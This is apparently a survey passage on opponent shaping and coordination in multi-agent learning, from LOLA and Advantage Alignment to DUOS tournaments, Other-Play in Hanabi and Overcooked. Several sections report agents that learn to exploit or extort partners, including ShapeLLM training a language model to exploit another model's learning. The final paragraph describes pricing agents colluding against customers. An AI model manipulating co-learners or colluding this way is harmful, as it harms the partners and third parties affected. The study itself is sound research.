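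The most recent of them is DUOS, which Lee and colleagues introduced in the same paper and which won their prisoner's dilemma tournament. It learns an update rule for the agent's policy, and once trained, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has observed. DUOS trained with copies of itself, naive learners of various speeds, fixed strategies, and opponents trained to exploit it. In the tournament it played a naive learner that learned faster than any it had trained with. By the end, that learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When the researchers instead froze DUOS's policy after the first match, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The learner had therefore been responding to DUOS's ongoing policy changes, which is good evidence of shaping. With copies of itself, DUOS reached 99.8% mutual cooperation, and results were similar with agents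 from other training runs.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape a partner without simulating its learning at all. The method modifies a quantity that most reinforcement-learning programs already calculate. The advantage of an action is the return the agent expects after taking it, minus the return it expected beforehand. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at time t, A¹(t), with

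A*(t) = A¹(t) + βγ [Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹(k)] A²(t).

The term in square brackets adds up the agent's own past advantages. The discount factor γ is less than 1, so recent advantages count for more. The sum is positive if the game has gone better than expected for the agent, and negative if it has gone worse. A²(t) is the partner's advantage, which shows whether the current moves are good for the partner. The weight β determines how much the shaping term counts.

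Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the partner, while defecting has advantages of +1 and −2. If the agent's advantage was +1 at each of the last two steps, the discounted sum of those advantages is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and the shaping term for cooperating is 0.9 × 1.71 × 2, or about 3.08. If the agent's advantage was −1 at each step instead, the term is about −3.08.

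| | A* for cooperating | A* for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Without the shaping term | −1 | +1 |
| After two good steps | +2.08 | −2.08 |
| After two bad steps | −4.08 | +4.08 |

Training teaches the agent a form of reciprocity. The agent becomes more likely to help its partner after good steps, even when helping lowers its own reward, and more likely to harm the partner after bad steps.

The derivation assumes that the partner learns to maximise its own return and that it more often chooses actions with higher expected return (the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its expected return). An agent that helps after being treated well raises the return its partner can expect from treating it well, so a partner that fits these assumptions will treat it well more often. Duque and colleagues also proved that, under a technical condition on the partner's policy, LOLA's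 shaping term can be rewritten as a similar product of the two players' advantages.

In the example, the agent learns to cooperate after good steps only if β is greater than about a third. The choice of β also mattered when Duque and colleagues trained agents on Commons Harvest, in which seven players eat apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. With β at 0.5, most agents ate as fast as they could. At 1, they each guarded a bush and ate with some restraint. At 2, they moved between bushes and left enough apples to regrow, which gave the highest joint return of the three. But in the test, where five copies of the agent shared the game with two greedy players, agents trained with β at 1 did best and those trained with β at 2 did poorly. Selecting for joint return among the cooperative agents would have picked the wrong policy for that test.

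The agents trained in self-play, mostly with current and earlier versions of themselves. The researchers then froze the policies and tested them with other agents. LOLA and M-FOS, by contrast, keep adjusting to a partner as they play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the frozen policy resembled tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, it cooperated with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors could not exploit it.

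During training, the method needs the partner's rewards to estimate A². These are available in self-play, but an agent learning alongside a stranger might have to guess them. Duque and colleagues faced this problem in a negotiation game where players' valuations are normally private. They made the valuations public because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had information that the ordinary learners lacked.

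Advantage Alignment's prisoner's dilemma result is less certain than those for LOLA and M-FOS. Lee and colleagues reproduced the other two but failed to reproduce this one in any of six runs, and they left Advantage Alignment out of their tournament. They rebuilt the experiment without the original code or exact payoffs, so their reconstruction may have caused the failure.

Part of the cooperation may also be a side effect of training. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* that an agent's past advantages would average zero if its estimates were perfect. While the agent is improving, its estimates lag behind and results keep exceeding them. The sum of past advantages is then positive on average, so the shaping term favours helping the partner. This bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then it may have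 kept the agents from settling into mutual defection.

The same paper applied the method to a simulation of climate investment with five companies and three investors, where it produced more total wealth than ordinary learning. All the companies shared one network and all the investors another, so we cannot tell from this result how either would do with unfamiliar partners. With several partners, the formula multiplies every partner's advantage by the same sum, so the shaping term does not distinguish a partner that helped the agent from one that harmed it.

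### What each method assumes about the partner

| Method | Partner's learning rule | Learning steps foreseen | Access to the partner's parameters or rewards | Can the partner be a shaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | A naive gradient step of known size | One | Both, though a model fitted to its moves can replace the parameters | No, the formula treats it as naive |
| POLA | A step that raises its own return with a limited change in behaviour | One update, which may combine several gradient steps | Both, with the same substitute | No |
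| M-FOS | No formula, but similar to the rule met in training | As many as in training (100 in the prisoner's dilemma) | Its policy in the prisoner's dilemma, and its rewards in the Coin Game | Yes, if training included other M-FOS agents |
| DUOS | No formula, but similar to the rules met in training | As many as in training (100 in the prisoner's dilemma) | Neither, once trained | Yes, training includes copies of itself |
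| Advantage Alignment | Any rule that raises its own return, with better actions chosen more often | No fixed number | Its rewards, during training | Yes, training is in self-play |

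## What happens when the partner does not learn as assumed

Extortion shows with simple arithmetic how badly a shaping strategy can do when a new partner responds differently from the one in training.

### Extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of extortion strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma in 2012. Each strategy forces a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the partner does. With the usual payoffs and an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner's average score per round, s, and the partner's, t, satisfy

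s − 1 = 3(t − 1).

As the partner keeps improving its own score, the extortioner gains three points for every point the partner gains above the payoff of 1 from mutual defection.

The strategy uses only the outcome of the previous round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only the partner defected, 7/26 if only the extortioner defected, and 0 if both defected. If the partner has learned to cooperate in every round, the long-run share f of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates satisfies f = (11/13)f + (7/26)(1 − f), so f = 7/11. The extortioner earns 3 in seven rounds out of eleven and 5 in the other four, an average of about 3.73. The partner earns 3 in the seven rounds and 0 in the other four, an average of about 1.91. The partner still has no better reply, because defecting in every round would earn it only 1.

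The table compares this with three other partners. The last column gives the most any strategy could earn in the long run against the same partner if that partner's strategy stayed fixed.

| Partner | Extortioner | Partner | Best possible against this partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learner that now always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Another extortioner | 1 | 1 | 1.91 |
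| Always-defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat gives both players the same long-run score, and the only equal scores that fit the equation are 1 each. Two extortioners also end at 1 each. Once both have defected in the same round, neither ever cooperates again. If they start from mutual cooperation, they reach mutual defection after about seven rounds on average. The extortioner's transfer gap is 2.73 with all three other partners. No strategy could have done better against always-defect, but tit-for-tat would have cooperated indefinitely with a cooperative partner.

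### When both agents shape

When two LOLA agents train together, each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) constructs a small game in which this mistake leaves both agents worse off than naive learners. Two people sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Pedalling forwards is easier, but if both riders do it, they push against each other. The first rider tries to minimise (x + y)² − 2x, and the second tries to minimise (x + y)² − 2y.

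Two naive learners settle where x + y = 1. At that point neither gains by changing its force slightly, and the average cost is 0. A LOLA rider also considers how its partner will react. With a step size of 0.1, a naive partner would reduce its own force by 0.2 at its next step for each extra unit of force the LOLA rider applies. Each unit less from the partner lowers the LOLA rider's cost by 2, so each extra unit of force seems to lower its cost by an extra 0.4.

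With a naive partner, the LOLA rider keeps pushing harder and the partner keeps giving way as predicted, so the LOLA rider's loss falls without limit while the partner's rises. When both riders use LOLA, each pushes harder, expecting the other to give way, but neither does. Their forces settle at x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9, and Letcher and colleagues measured the same average over 300 runs. The overshoot grows with the step size, and at step sizes of one quarter or more the forces never settle.

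Letcher and colleagues called this behaviour "arrogant". *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) explains that LOLA agents assume they can shape a naive partner and need not adapt to being shaped themselves. A natural remedy is to extend second-order LOLA, which expects a LOLA partner, to higher orders. In the tandem game with a step size of 0.1, the mismatch between the predicted and actual updates shrank from 0.08 for ordinary LOLA to 0.000002 for the sixth order, but with a step size of 1, it grew from 128 to 131,072.

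Willi and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to produce pairs of updates that predict each other correctly. Their method, COLA, worked with a wider range of step sizes. But they proved that agents which predict each other correctly can still move away from a stable resting point of the game, like x + y = 1 in the tandem game. Earlier work had suggested that LOLA's false assumption about its partner caused this failure, but the proof shows that the assumption cannot fully explain it. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, COLA agents reached nearly the highest possible joint payoff without learning tit-for-tat.

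Letcher and colleagues instead weakened the shaping term when it conflicted with the agent's ordinary learning direction or when the agents were near a fixed point. Agents trained this way had an average loss of 0 in the tandem game and still mostly learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained without the shaping term mostly defected.

### A partner that trains for longer

POLA, the variant of LOLA that penalises changes in behaviour, also looks only a short way ahead, so a partner that trains for much longer might find weaknesses that POLA does not account for. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the Coin Game by freezing trained agents and pairing them with a tree-search program, which simulates many continuations of the game before each move and picks the move that looks best for itself. Its play approximates a best response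 to the frozen agent.

The researchers compared POLA with their own method, Best Response Shaping (BRS). During BRS training, a network called the detective learns to play a best response to many versions of the agent. The detective simulates short stretches of the game with each version to find out how it behaves. The agent then learns which behaviour leads the detective to respond in the way that benefits the agent most. BRS agents also train in self-play, to encourage cooperation with copies of themselves.

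The tree search cooperated fully with the BRS agents. It sometimes defected against the POLA agents and earned more than it would have by always cooperating. The table gives the agents' average returns with two other partners, along with the returns of a program that always cooperates.

| Partner | BRS | POLA | Always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Always-defect | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.31 |

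BRS cooperated almost perfectly with itself, but POLA lost less to a partner that always defected. Aghajohari and colleagues interpret this as stronger retaliation by POLA. However, in their games between BRS and POLA agents, POLA retaliated less often. It did so in only 22 of the 72 cases where it had cooperated and BRS had defected, while BRS did so in 798 of the 950 cases where the roles were reversed. POLA also opened with cooperation only 56% of the time, compared with almost 100% for BRS. POLA may therefore have done better against the always-defecting partner partly because it defected more often in general.

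The POLA average also hides large differences between training runs. Two of the six POLA agents exploited unconditional cooperators and other POLA agents, but failed to cooperate with copies of themselves. The other four cooperated with their copies, but the tree search and other POLA agents exploited them.

The tree-search test favours BRS to some extent, because the tree search closely resembles the detective. Always-defect is much less like the detective because it never responds to anything, and BRS did worse than POLA against it.

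Aghajohari and colleagues also trained BRS agents without self-play. These agents earned a high return with the tree search, which had to cooperate a lot to get a little cooperation back. They exploited unconditional cooperators and didn't cooperate with their own copies. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, they learned to defect first and then copy the partner's previous move, so two of them would defect in every round. When trained with exact gradients, the agents learned extortion. Extortion works best on a partner that always finds its best response, so training with only such a partner rewards it. With self-play included, BRS agents in the Coin Game cooperated with the tree search, with unconditional cooperators and with their own copies.

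### A partner that stops learning

A partner may also learn less than the agent expects. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Shaper, a simplified version of M-FOS. A single network chooses the moves and keeps its memory across episodes, so it can track how the partner changes. Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Shaper averaged −0.1 and the learners −2.8.

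They then tested Shaper with a learner that stopped updating after two episodes, which had never happened in training. Once the learner stops, the agent should play a best response to its final policy. Shaper's average fell to −0.8, but it still adapted, exploiting partners that had stopped while they were cooperative and defecting against those that had stopped as defectors. When the researchers erased its memory between episodes, it averaged only −1.25. The Good Shepherd, an earlier shaping method with no memory of past episodes, kept using its shaping strategy on partners that had stopped learning.

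Khan and colleagues also gave the partner, a naive learner, more time to learn by continuing the Coin Game for 5,000 episodes, but this did not help it escape exploitation. Shaper's return rose from 4.63 to 5.21 per episode, and the partner's fell from −3.35 to −4.84. In the BRS experiments, the tree search found a way to exploit POLA, but it planned ahead and could simulate the agent it was playing.

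An agent can earn a high return in the Coin Game without shaping its partner. Khan and colleagues found that an experienced agent could take all the coins before a beginner reached them, which left the beginner with almost nothing to learn from. They changed the players' view of the board and checked that a beginner could still learn alongside an experienced naive agent. They also found that an agent can often tell from the positions on the board whether a player has just defected. The Good Shepherd could therefore do as well as Shaper in this game without memory, which makes the Coin Game a weak test of whether an agent can track a changing partner.

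The same paper includes a cross-play test in a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma. Players collect tokens marked "cooperate" or "defect", and the mix each player holds sets its probability of cooperating when they interact. Khan and colleagues trained agents using each of the three methods, with naive learners as partners, then froze the networks' weights and paired the agents with one another. The table gives the return per episode of the agent on the left.

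| Agent | Naive learner (training) | Shaper | Good Shepherd | M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44 | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 15.49 | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

Shaper and the Good Shepherd each did better with the other than with a copy of itself or with the naive learners it had trained with. Shaper's transfer gap is therefore negative with the Good Shepherd, at about −6, while with M-FOS it is about +15. The Good Shepherd earned nothing with a copy of itself and slightly more with M-FOS. M-FOS did well with a copy of itself but poorly with both of the others.

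For comparison, two naive learners that trained together earned 5.56 each. Shaper and M-FOS together did little better, and the Good Shepherd and M-FOS did worse. These results come from only five training runs per method, but the differences are large. A self-play score would have made the Good Shepherd look useless and M-FOS look almost as good as Shaper.

### Partners that start from different policies

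*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts this approach to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The method, ShapeLLM, adds a running count of past outcomes to the shaper's prompt. The partner is another copy of the model, which updates its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The researchers varied the partner's initial cooperation rate by changing the letters that stood for its two moves, using letters for which the untrained model cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

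The shaper exploited all three partners. In a prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 4, it averaged 3.99, 3.95 and 3.98 a round, and its partners got between 0.01 and 0.07. Training differed with each partner. The shaper reduced its own cooperation faster when the partner started out cooperating than when the partner started out defecting.

The researchers trained a new shaper for each partner and adjusted settings such as the learning rate. In the final evaluation, each shaper played the partner it had trained with, so the experiment did not test transfer. The results show that the training procedure works from several starting points, but not that one trained shaper could handle all three partners.

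A control experiment in the same paper suggests that the starting policy can strongly affect the result. It used Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to swerve or go straight. Going straight scores highest if the other driver swerves, but if both go straight they crash. The researchers trained two ordinary learners together and gave one of them extra information about earlier rounds of the episode. That learner averaged 2.60 and its partner 1.38, a gap that could easily have been mistaken for shaping. They then changed the letters that labelled the partner's moves, which made the partner go straight more often at the start. The better-informed learner now averaged 1.00 and its partner 3.00. ShapeLLM still scored higher than this partner after training with it.

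### A tournament of shapers

Lee and colleagues tested DUOS, their learned update rule, more broadly in a tournament. In every game except the Coin Game, each pair of methods played 50 matches of 20 rounds, repeated 128 times for every pair of training runs. A method's score is its own average reward with all the other entrants, excluding copies of itself. The table rescales the scores so that the best entrant in each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The second column lists the information each method receives about its partner in the first four games.

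| Method | Information about the partner | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching Pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Observed moves | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Shaper | Observed moves | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| M-FOS | Exact policy | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| LOLA | Observed moves, payoffs | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.87 | – |
| POLA | Observed moves, payoffs | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.93 | – |
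| Naive learner | Exact policy | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Reciprocator | Exact policy, payoffs, practice matches | 0.16 | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Reciprocator gives its agent an extra reward tied to the partner's return. A version of M-FOS that observes moves instead of policies and a reconstruction of COALA-PG were tested in only some of the games, and the COALA-PG reconstruction came last in the prisoner's dilemma. DUOS had the highest average over the five games, 0.82, followed by Shaper with 0.71 and M-FOS with 0.61. DUOS and Shaper observed only moves but outscored M-FOS, which observed the partner's exact policy, so access to that policy was not enough to do well.

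DUOS did not shape its partners in every game. In the Coin Game, its rule was almost identical to an ordinary learning rule. In Chicken and the stag hunt, it used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

The unscaled results in the prisoner's dilemma show how much these methods depend on a partner that gives in. M-FOS earned 3.88 a round with the naive learner, the kind of partner it had trained with, and between 1.05 and 2.61 with the other partners. DUOS earned 3.96 with the naive learner and between 1.28 and 2.58 with the others. Among pairs of different shapers, DUOS and LOLA came closest to full cooperation, with DUOS earning 2.58 and LOLA 2.76. DUOS scored lower than its partner in six of its eight pairings but still won the tournament, because it counted each method's own reward, not its lead over the partner.

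The failures were worst in Chicken. In this version, each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. M-FOS and Shaper had trained only with naive learners, which learn to swerve, and scored 3.91 and 3.92 with them. When paired with each other, they mostly crashed and scored 0.06 and 0.26. Either could have scored about 1 by swerving. They also had the two lowest scores when paired with copies of themselves.

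Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and Shaper learned mainly to exploit because they trained only with naive learners. This is plausible, but the researchers did not check it by training either method with other partners in Chicken. POLA, whose formula assumes a naive partner, did almost as badly when paired with a copy of itself. LOLA makes the same kind of assumption but scored about halfway between the best and the worst. In the stag hunt, however, Shaper and M-FOS had the two highest self-play scores. The same training does less harm in that game because the outcome that a shaper pushes its partner towards is also best for the partner.

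Scores in a tournament like this also depend on who else enters. Lee and colleagues added Shaper to the Chicken tournament after calculating the first results. DUOS fell from first to third, and the naive learner's rescaled score rose from 0.20 to 0.87, although neither method had changed. Against Shaper, the naive learner swerved and earned 0.98, while most of the other methods crashed.

In the Chicken tournament without Shaper, a DUOS rule trained on Chicken itself gave way to M-FOS and earned 0.98 instead of 0.11, and its average score rose from 1.81 to 2.11. But its exploitability rose from 0.02 to 0.89, because a partner could now profit by always going straight. Giving way also raised the scores of M-FOS and POLA so much that DUOS dropped from first place to third.

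The final stage of DUOS's training was meant to reduce exploitability. The researchers repeatedly trained new opponents to do as well as possible against the current rule, then added them to the rule's training partners. To measure the effect, they trained separate exploiters that DUOS had not trained against. In Matching Pennies, exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144, with a decrease in all ten runs. DUOS also improved in the Matching Pennies tournament against six methods that had played no part in its training, beating three of them before this stage and all six afterwards.

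In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, and it fell in three of five runs, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that an opponent trained for its own return may do best by cooperating in this game, and DUOS then learns little from it about resisting exploitation. In Matching Pennies, which is zero-sum, the opponent can gain only what DUOS loses.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce each method's published results before entering it. Besides Advantage Alignment, they left out LOQA, which shapes a partner using estimates of how much the partner values each action. LOQA succeeded in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with the settings in its released code. Reciprocator failed all eight runs with its published formula and passed all eight with its released code, so they used the code. Shaper fell slightly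 short of its target in the prisoner's dilemma, but they entered it anyway.

COALA-PG had no released code, so it had to be reconstructed. The reconstruction learned to shape naive learners but did not reproduce the paper's results for training with a mixture of partners. The tournament therefore used a version trained only with naive learners, as the M-FOS and Shaper entries were. DUOS had trained with a wider range of partners, so its lead may come from that variety as much as from its method.

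## Conventions that only the training partners share

Two shapers that crash in Chicken are each trying to make the other give way. Agents with a shared reward have no such conflict, but they can do just as badly with a new partner if the two have learned different conventions.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They get a reward only if they choose the same lever, and the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

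Two agents that train together learn to pull the same lever. At first, each pulls every lever about 10% of the time. Suppose one agent happens to pull the third lever 12% of the time. Pulling that lever now earns the other agent 0.12 on average, while the other 1-point levers earn about 0.10 and the 0.9 lever about 0.09. The other agent starts to pull the third lever more often, which makes it more rewarding for the first agent too. Before long, both agents always pull it and earn 1, the highest possible return.

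In another run, the agents may favor a different lever early on. Agents from two separate runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average and the transfer gap is 0.89. More training cannot close the gap, because both agents already earn a perfect return in training.

The same thing can happen in any game with symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the actions, observations and states that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one with the 0.9 lever is not. If both members of a team relabel their policies in the same way, their return stays the same. A convention that relies on arbitrary labels therefore has equivalents that earn the same return in training, so the reward gives the team no incentive to learn the version a stranger would pick.

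Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes the training objective. Instead of maximising the return J(π₁, π₂) of two policies that can agree on labels, it maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a symmetry that the program draws at random for each game. An agent that always pulls the third lever now meets a partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine 1-point levers, so it earns 0.11 even in training. The 0.9 lever has no equivalents, and relabelling never moves it. Two agents that both choose it earn 0.9. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained with Other-Play settled on this lever and earned 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs. Ordinary self-play has no reason to choose it, because a team can earn more with any of the others.

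The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner is likely to choose it too. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that the best way to play with a population of ordinary self-play agents is to pick at random among the 1-point levers. The table gives the average return of the agent on the left.

| Agent | Its own training partner | Self-play agent from another run | Other-Play agent from another run |
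|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Other-Play | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

If a share s of all partners use Other-Play and the rest learned by self-play, choosing the 0.9 lever earns 0.9s on average, and choosing any other lever earns (1 − s)/9. The 0.9 lever is the better choice once s exceeds about 11%, so Other-Play needs only a relatively small share of partners to use it too in this game.

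### Other-Play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers and try to play the cards of each colour in ascending order. The highest possible score is 25. The five colours have identical roles, so there are 120 ways to relabel them without changing the game.

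The researchers trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. The table gives the average scores.

| Training method | With itself | With the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

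Other-Play barely lowered the self-play score and raised the cross-play score by nearly 13 points. Without it, agents from different runs sometimes learned conflicting conventions. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean it should play its second card.

In the last two rows, the agents also learned to predict whether each card was playable. This helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, although it doesn't use symmetries. Hu and colleagues attribute this to agents being encouraged to act on the information they actually have about the cards, so that they rely less on private codes.

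Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to its score with people.

Even after Other-Play training, some agents were incompatible with each other. One used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours does not disrupt this code, because the code treats all colours alike. More generally, Treutlein and colleagues prove that a game can have several policies that do equally well under Other-Play's objective but fail with one another, and that the method has no consistent way to choose between them. Suppose two players try twice to pick the same one of two identical levers, and see each other's first choice before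 making the second. If they match the first time, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule works under any relabelling, but a player who repeats will fail with one who switches.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, and not imperfect training, may explain why Other-Play agents scored over 8 points less with each other than with themselves. They fix this by adding a tie-breaking rule, and prove that the result is optimal if all designers use the same rule. However, they see this as a reason to redefine the problem, because the research was meant to avoid having to agree on an arbitrary rule in advance.

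### Measuring the loss

The scores in these examples are on different scales. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure that expresses the loss as a share of the training return. They called the underlying effect joint policy correlation, meaning that the policies in a pair fit each other because they learned together. Calculated from a cross-play table, the average proportional loss is

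R = (D − O) / D,

where D is the average return of pairs that trained together and O is the average return of pairs from different runs. In the lever game, self-play has a loss of 0.89 and Other-Play has none.

R depends on how much reward the agents can earn without coordinating. In the driving example, D is 1 and O is 0.5, so the loss is 50%. If the drivers also received 9 points a game for something unrelated, D would be 10, O would be 9.5 and the loss would be 5%, although they would crash just as often. The measure therefore works best for comparing methods within one game.

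Lanctot and colleagues paired independent learners, which treat their co-players as part of the environment, with partners from the same training run and from different runs. The agents moved around small grid worlds and saw only the area near them. In laser tag, a player who hit the opponent twice with a light beam scored a point and sent the opponent to a new starting position. On the first map, pairs that trained together scored 30.44 points in total, and pairs from different runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. PSRO, a method from the same paper that trains agents against mixtures of earlier policies, reduced all three losses to 15% or less.

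Two other games in the same grid worlds had almost no loss. The loss was 0.3% when the players collected apples and could not tag each other, and 2.2% when both scored a point once each had reached its own destination. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because the players did not need to coordinate. The players shared a reward in the second game, so a shared reward is not enough to cause the problem.

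We should therefore expect large losses when an agent's best action depends on what its partner does and several combinations of actions work about equally well. The losses should be larger if the agents see little of each other, because they have less chance to notice a mismatch and correct it. The laser tag results fit this, since the losses grew as the maps got larger and the agents saw a smaller part of them. But laser tag is an awkward test of coordination, because players score by hitting each other. A lower total score could mean that players from different runs were better at avoiding each other's beams.

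### Getting in the way in Overcooked

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, studied what agents do when a convention fails. They trained pairs of cooks in a small Overcooked kitchen with two main learning rules, using twelve training runs for each. MAPPO is a standard method for training teams, designed by people. Disco103 was discovered by a computer that tested how well agents learned in single-player games.

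The original-team return is what an agent earns with the partner it trained with. The held-out return is its average with ten other partners: four policies trained by reinforcement learning, four trained to copy demonstrations, and two scripted programs that can each prepare and deliver soup without help. Training included small rewards for intermediate steps such as filling a pot, but both returns count only delivered soup. The table also gives each agent's held-out return before training and splits the held-out return by type of partner. The figures for untrained agents and for the eight learned partners follow from the averages that Luo and Li report.

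| | MAPPO | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Original-team return | 18.49 | 2.81 |
| Held-out return | 2.99 | 9.96 |
| Held-out return before training | 12.80 | 13.34 |
| Return with the two scripted partners | 11.48 | 47.24 |
| Return with the eight learned partners | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Time spent colliding with or blocking held-out partners | 28.13% | 12.77% |

MAPPO did much better than Disco103 with its training partner and much worse with the held-out partners. Its transfer gap is 15.5 points, while Disco103's is about −7. Agents trained with either rule did worse with the held-out partners than untrained agents did, which is a strong Goodhart effect.

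Luo and Li attribute the failure to how the cooks move. The kitchen is cramped, and two cooks who train together can learn fixed routes that keep them out of each other's way. A new partner takes different routes, so the cooks collide or block each other. MAPPO training raised the share of time lost this way by 18 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for Disco103. Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO teaches agents rigid conventions and that Disco103 keeps them more flexible.

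Disco103's advantage comes entirely from the two scripted programs, which suggests a simpler explanation. These programs earned about 64 points a game with an untrained agent, because they can do all the cooking themselves and only need the other cook to stay out of the way. An agent that has learned little may obstruct them less than one that keeps trying to carry out its half of a routine, and Disco103's low return with its original team shows that it had learned little about this kitchen. With the eight learned partners, MAPPO did slightly better than Disco103, and its return had risen from about 0.1 to 0.9 during training. One could separate flexibility from inexperience by comparing Disco103 with MAPPO agents whose training stopped at the same original-team return.

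Collisions and lost soup are also only correlated. MAPPO's collisions increased most with the partners that copied demonstrations, by nearly 29 points, but those partners delivered very little soup with any agent. With the scripted partners, where MAPPO lost 52 points of return, collisions rose by only about 8 points. Blocking probably explains part of this loss, since one blocked doorway or counter can delay a delivery, but the experiment does not show how much.

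In another version of the experiment, the partner learned from games in a separate copy of the kitchen, so it could not adapt to the agent. MAPPO's held-out return still fell by 9.2 points during training, compared with 9.8 when both adapted. An agent can evidently become too specialised to a partner even if the partner is not adapting to it.

The same study included a navigation task in which each agent had to reach its own goal. After about a million training steps, MAPPO agents completed 94.5% of games with their training partners and 95.0% with held-out partners, so MAPPO does not always produce rigid conventions. As in Lanctot and colleagues' experiments, the loss from switching partners largely disappeared in a task where the agents could mostly act independently. Disco103 completed 67.7% of games with its training partners and only 46.1% with held-out ones, although its average return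 with held-out partners was slightly higher than MAPPO's. Disco103's advantage with new partners in Overcooked does not seem to be a general property of the rule.

### Language models as partners

Separately trained language models may share conventions picked up from human writing. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested this in Hanabi with two models from 2025. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored between these two levels. By contrast, self-play agents trained specifically for Hanabi do far worse when paired with each other than with copies of themselves.

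The evidence is thin, and Ramesh and colleagues call it preliminary. They tested one pair of models with one style of prompt, in which each model kept its own notes on the game. In the larger teams, most players were copies of the same model. Both models scored far below the 24 points that specialised agents reach in self-play. Those agents rely partly on elaborate codes, and a team without them has less to lose when a new player joins.

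*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a different situation, in which copies of one language model played a single round without communicating. The researchers told each copy that the other player was running the same model, and rotated the labels of the options so that a habit of picking the first one would not look like coordination. Most of the thirteen models did fairly well when both players had to choose the same option. When they had to choose different options, several of the smaller models came close to the worst possible result. Two copies that reason in the same way tend to reach the same answer, which helps only if the answers should match. The experiment did not pair different models, which may find different options obvious.

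### Conventions between rivals

Agents whose interests conflict can also develop conventions. The best-studied examples are pricing programs. In a simulation that the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, two competing firms set prices repeatedly, each using Q-learning and seeing only the last pair of prices. The programs usually learn to keep prices well above the competitive level, even though nobody instructs them to cooperate. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. It comes at the expense of the firms' customers, who are better off if it does not carry over to new partners.

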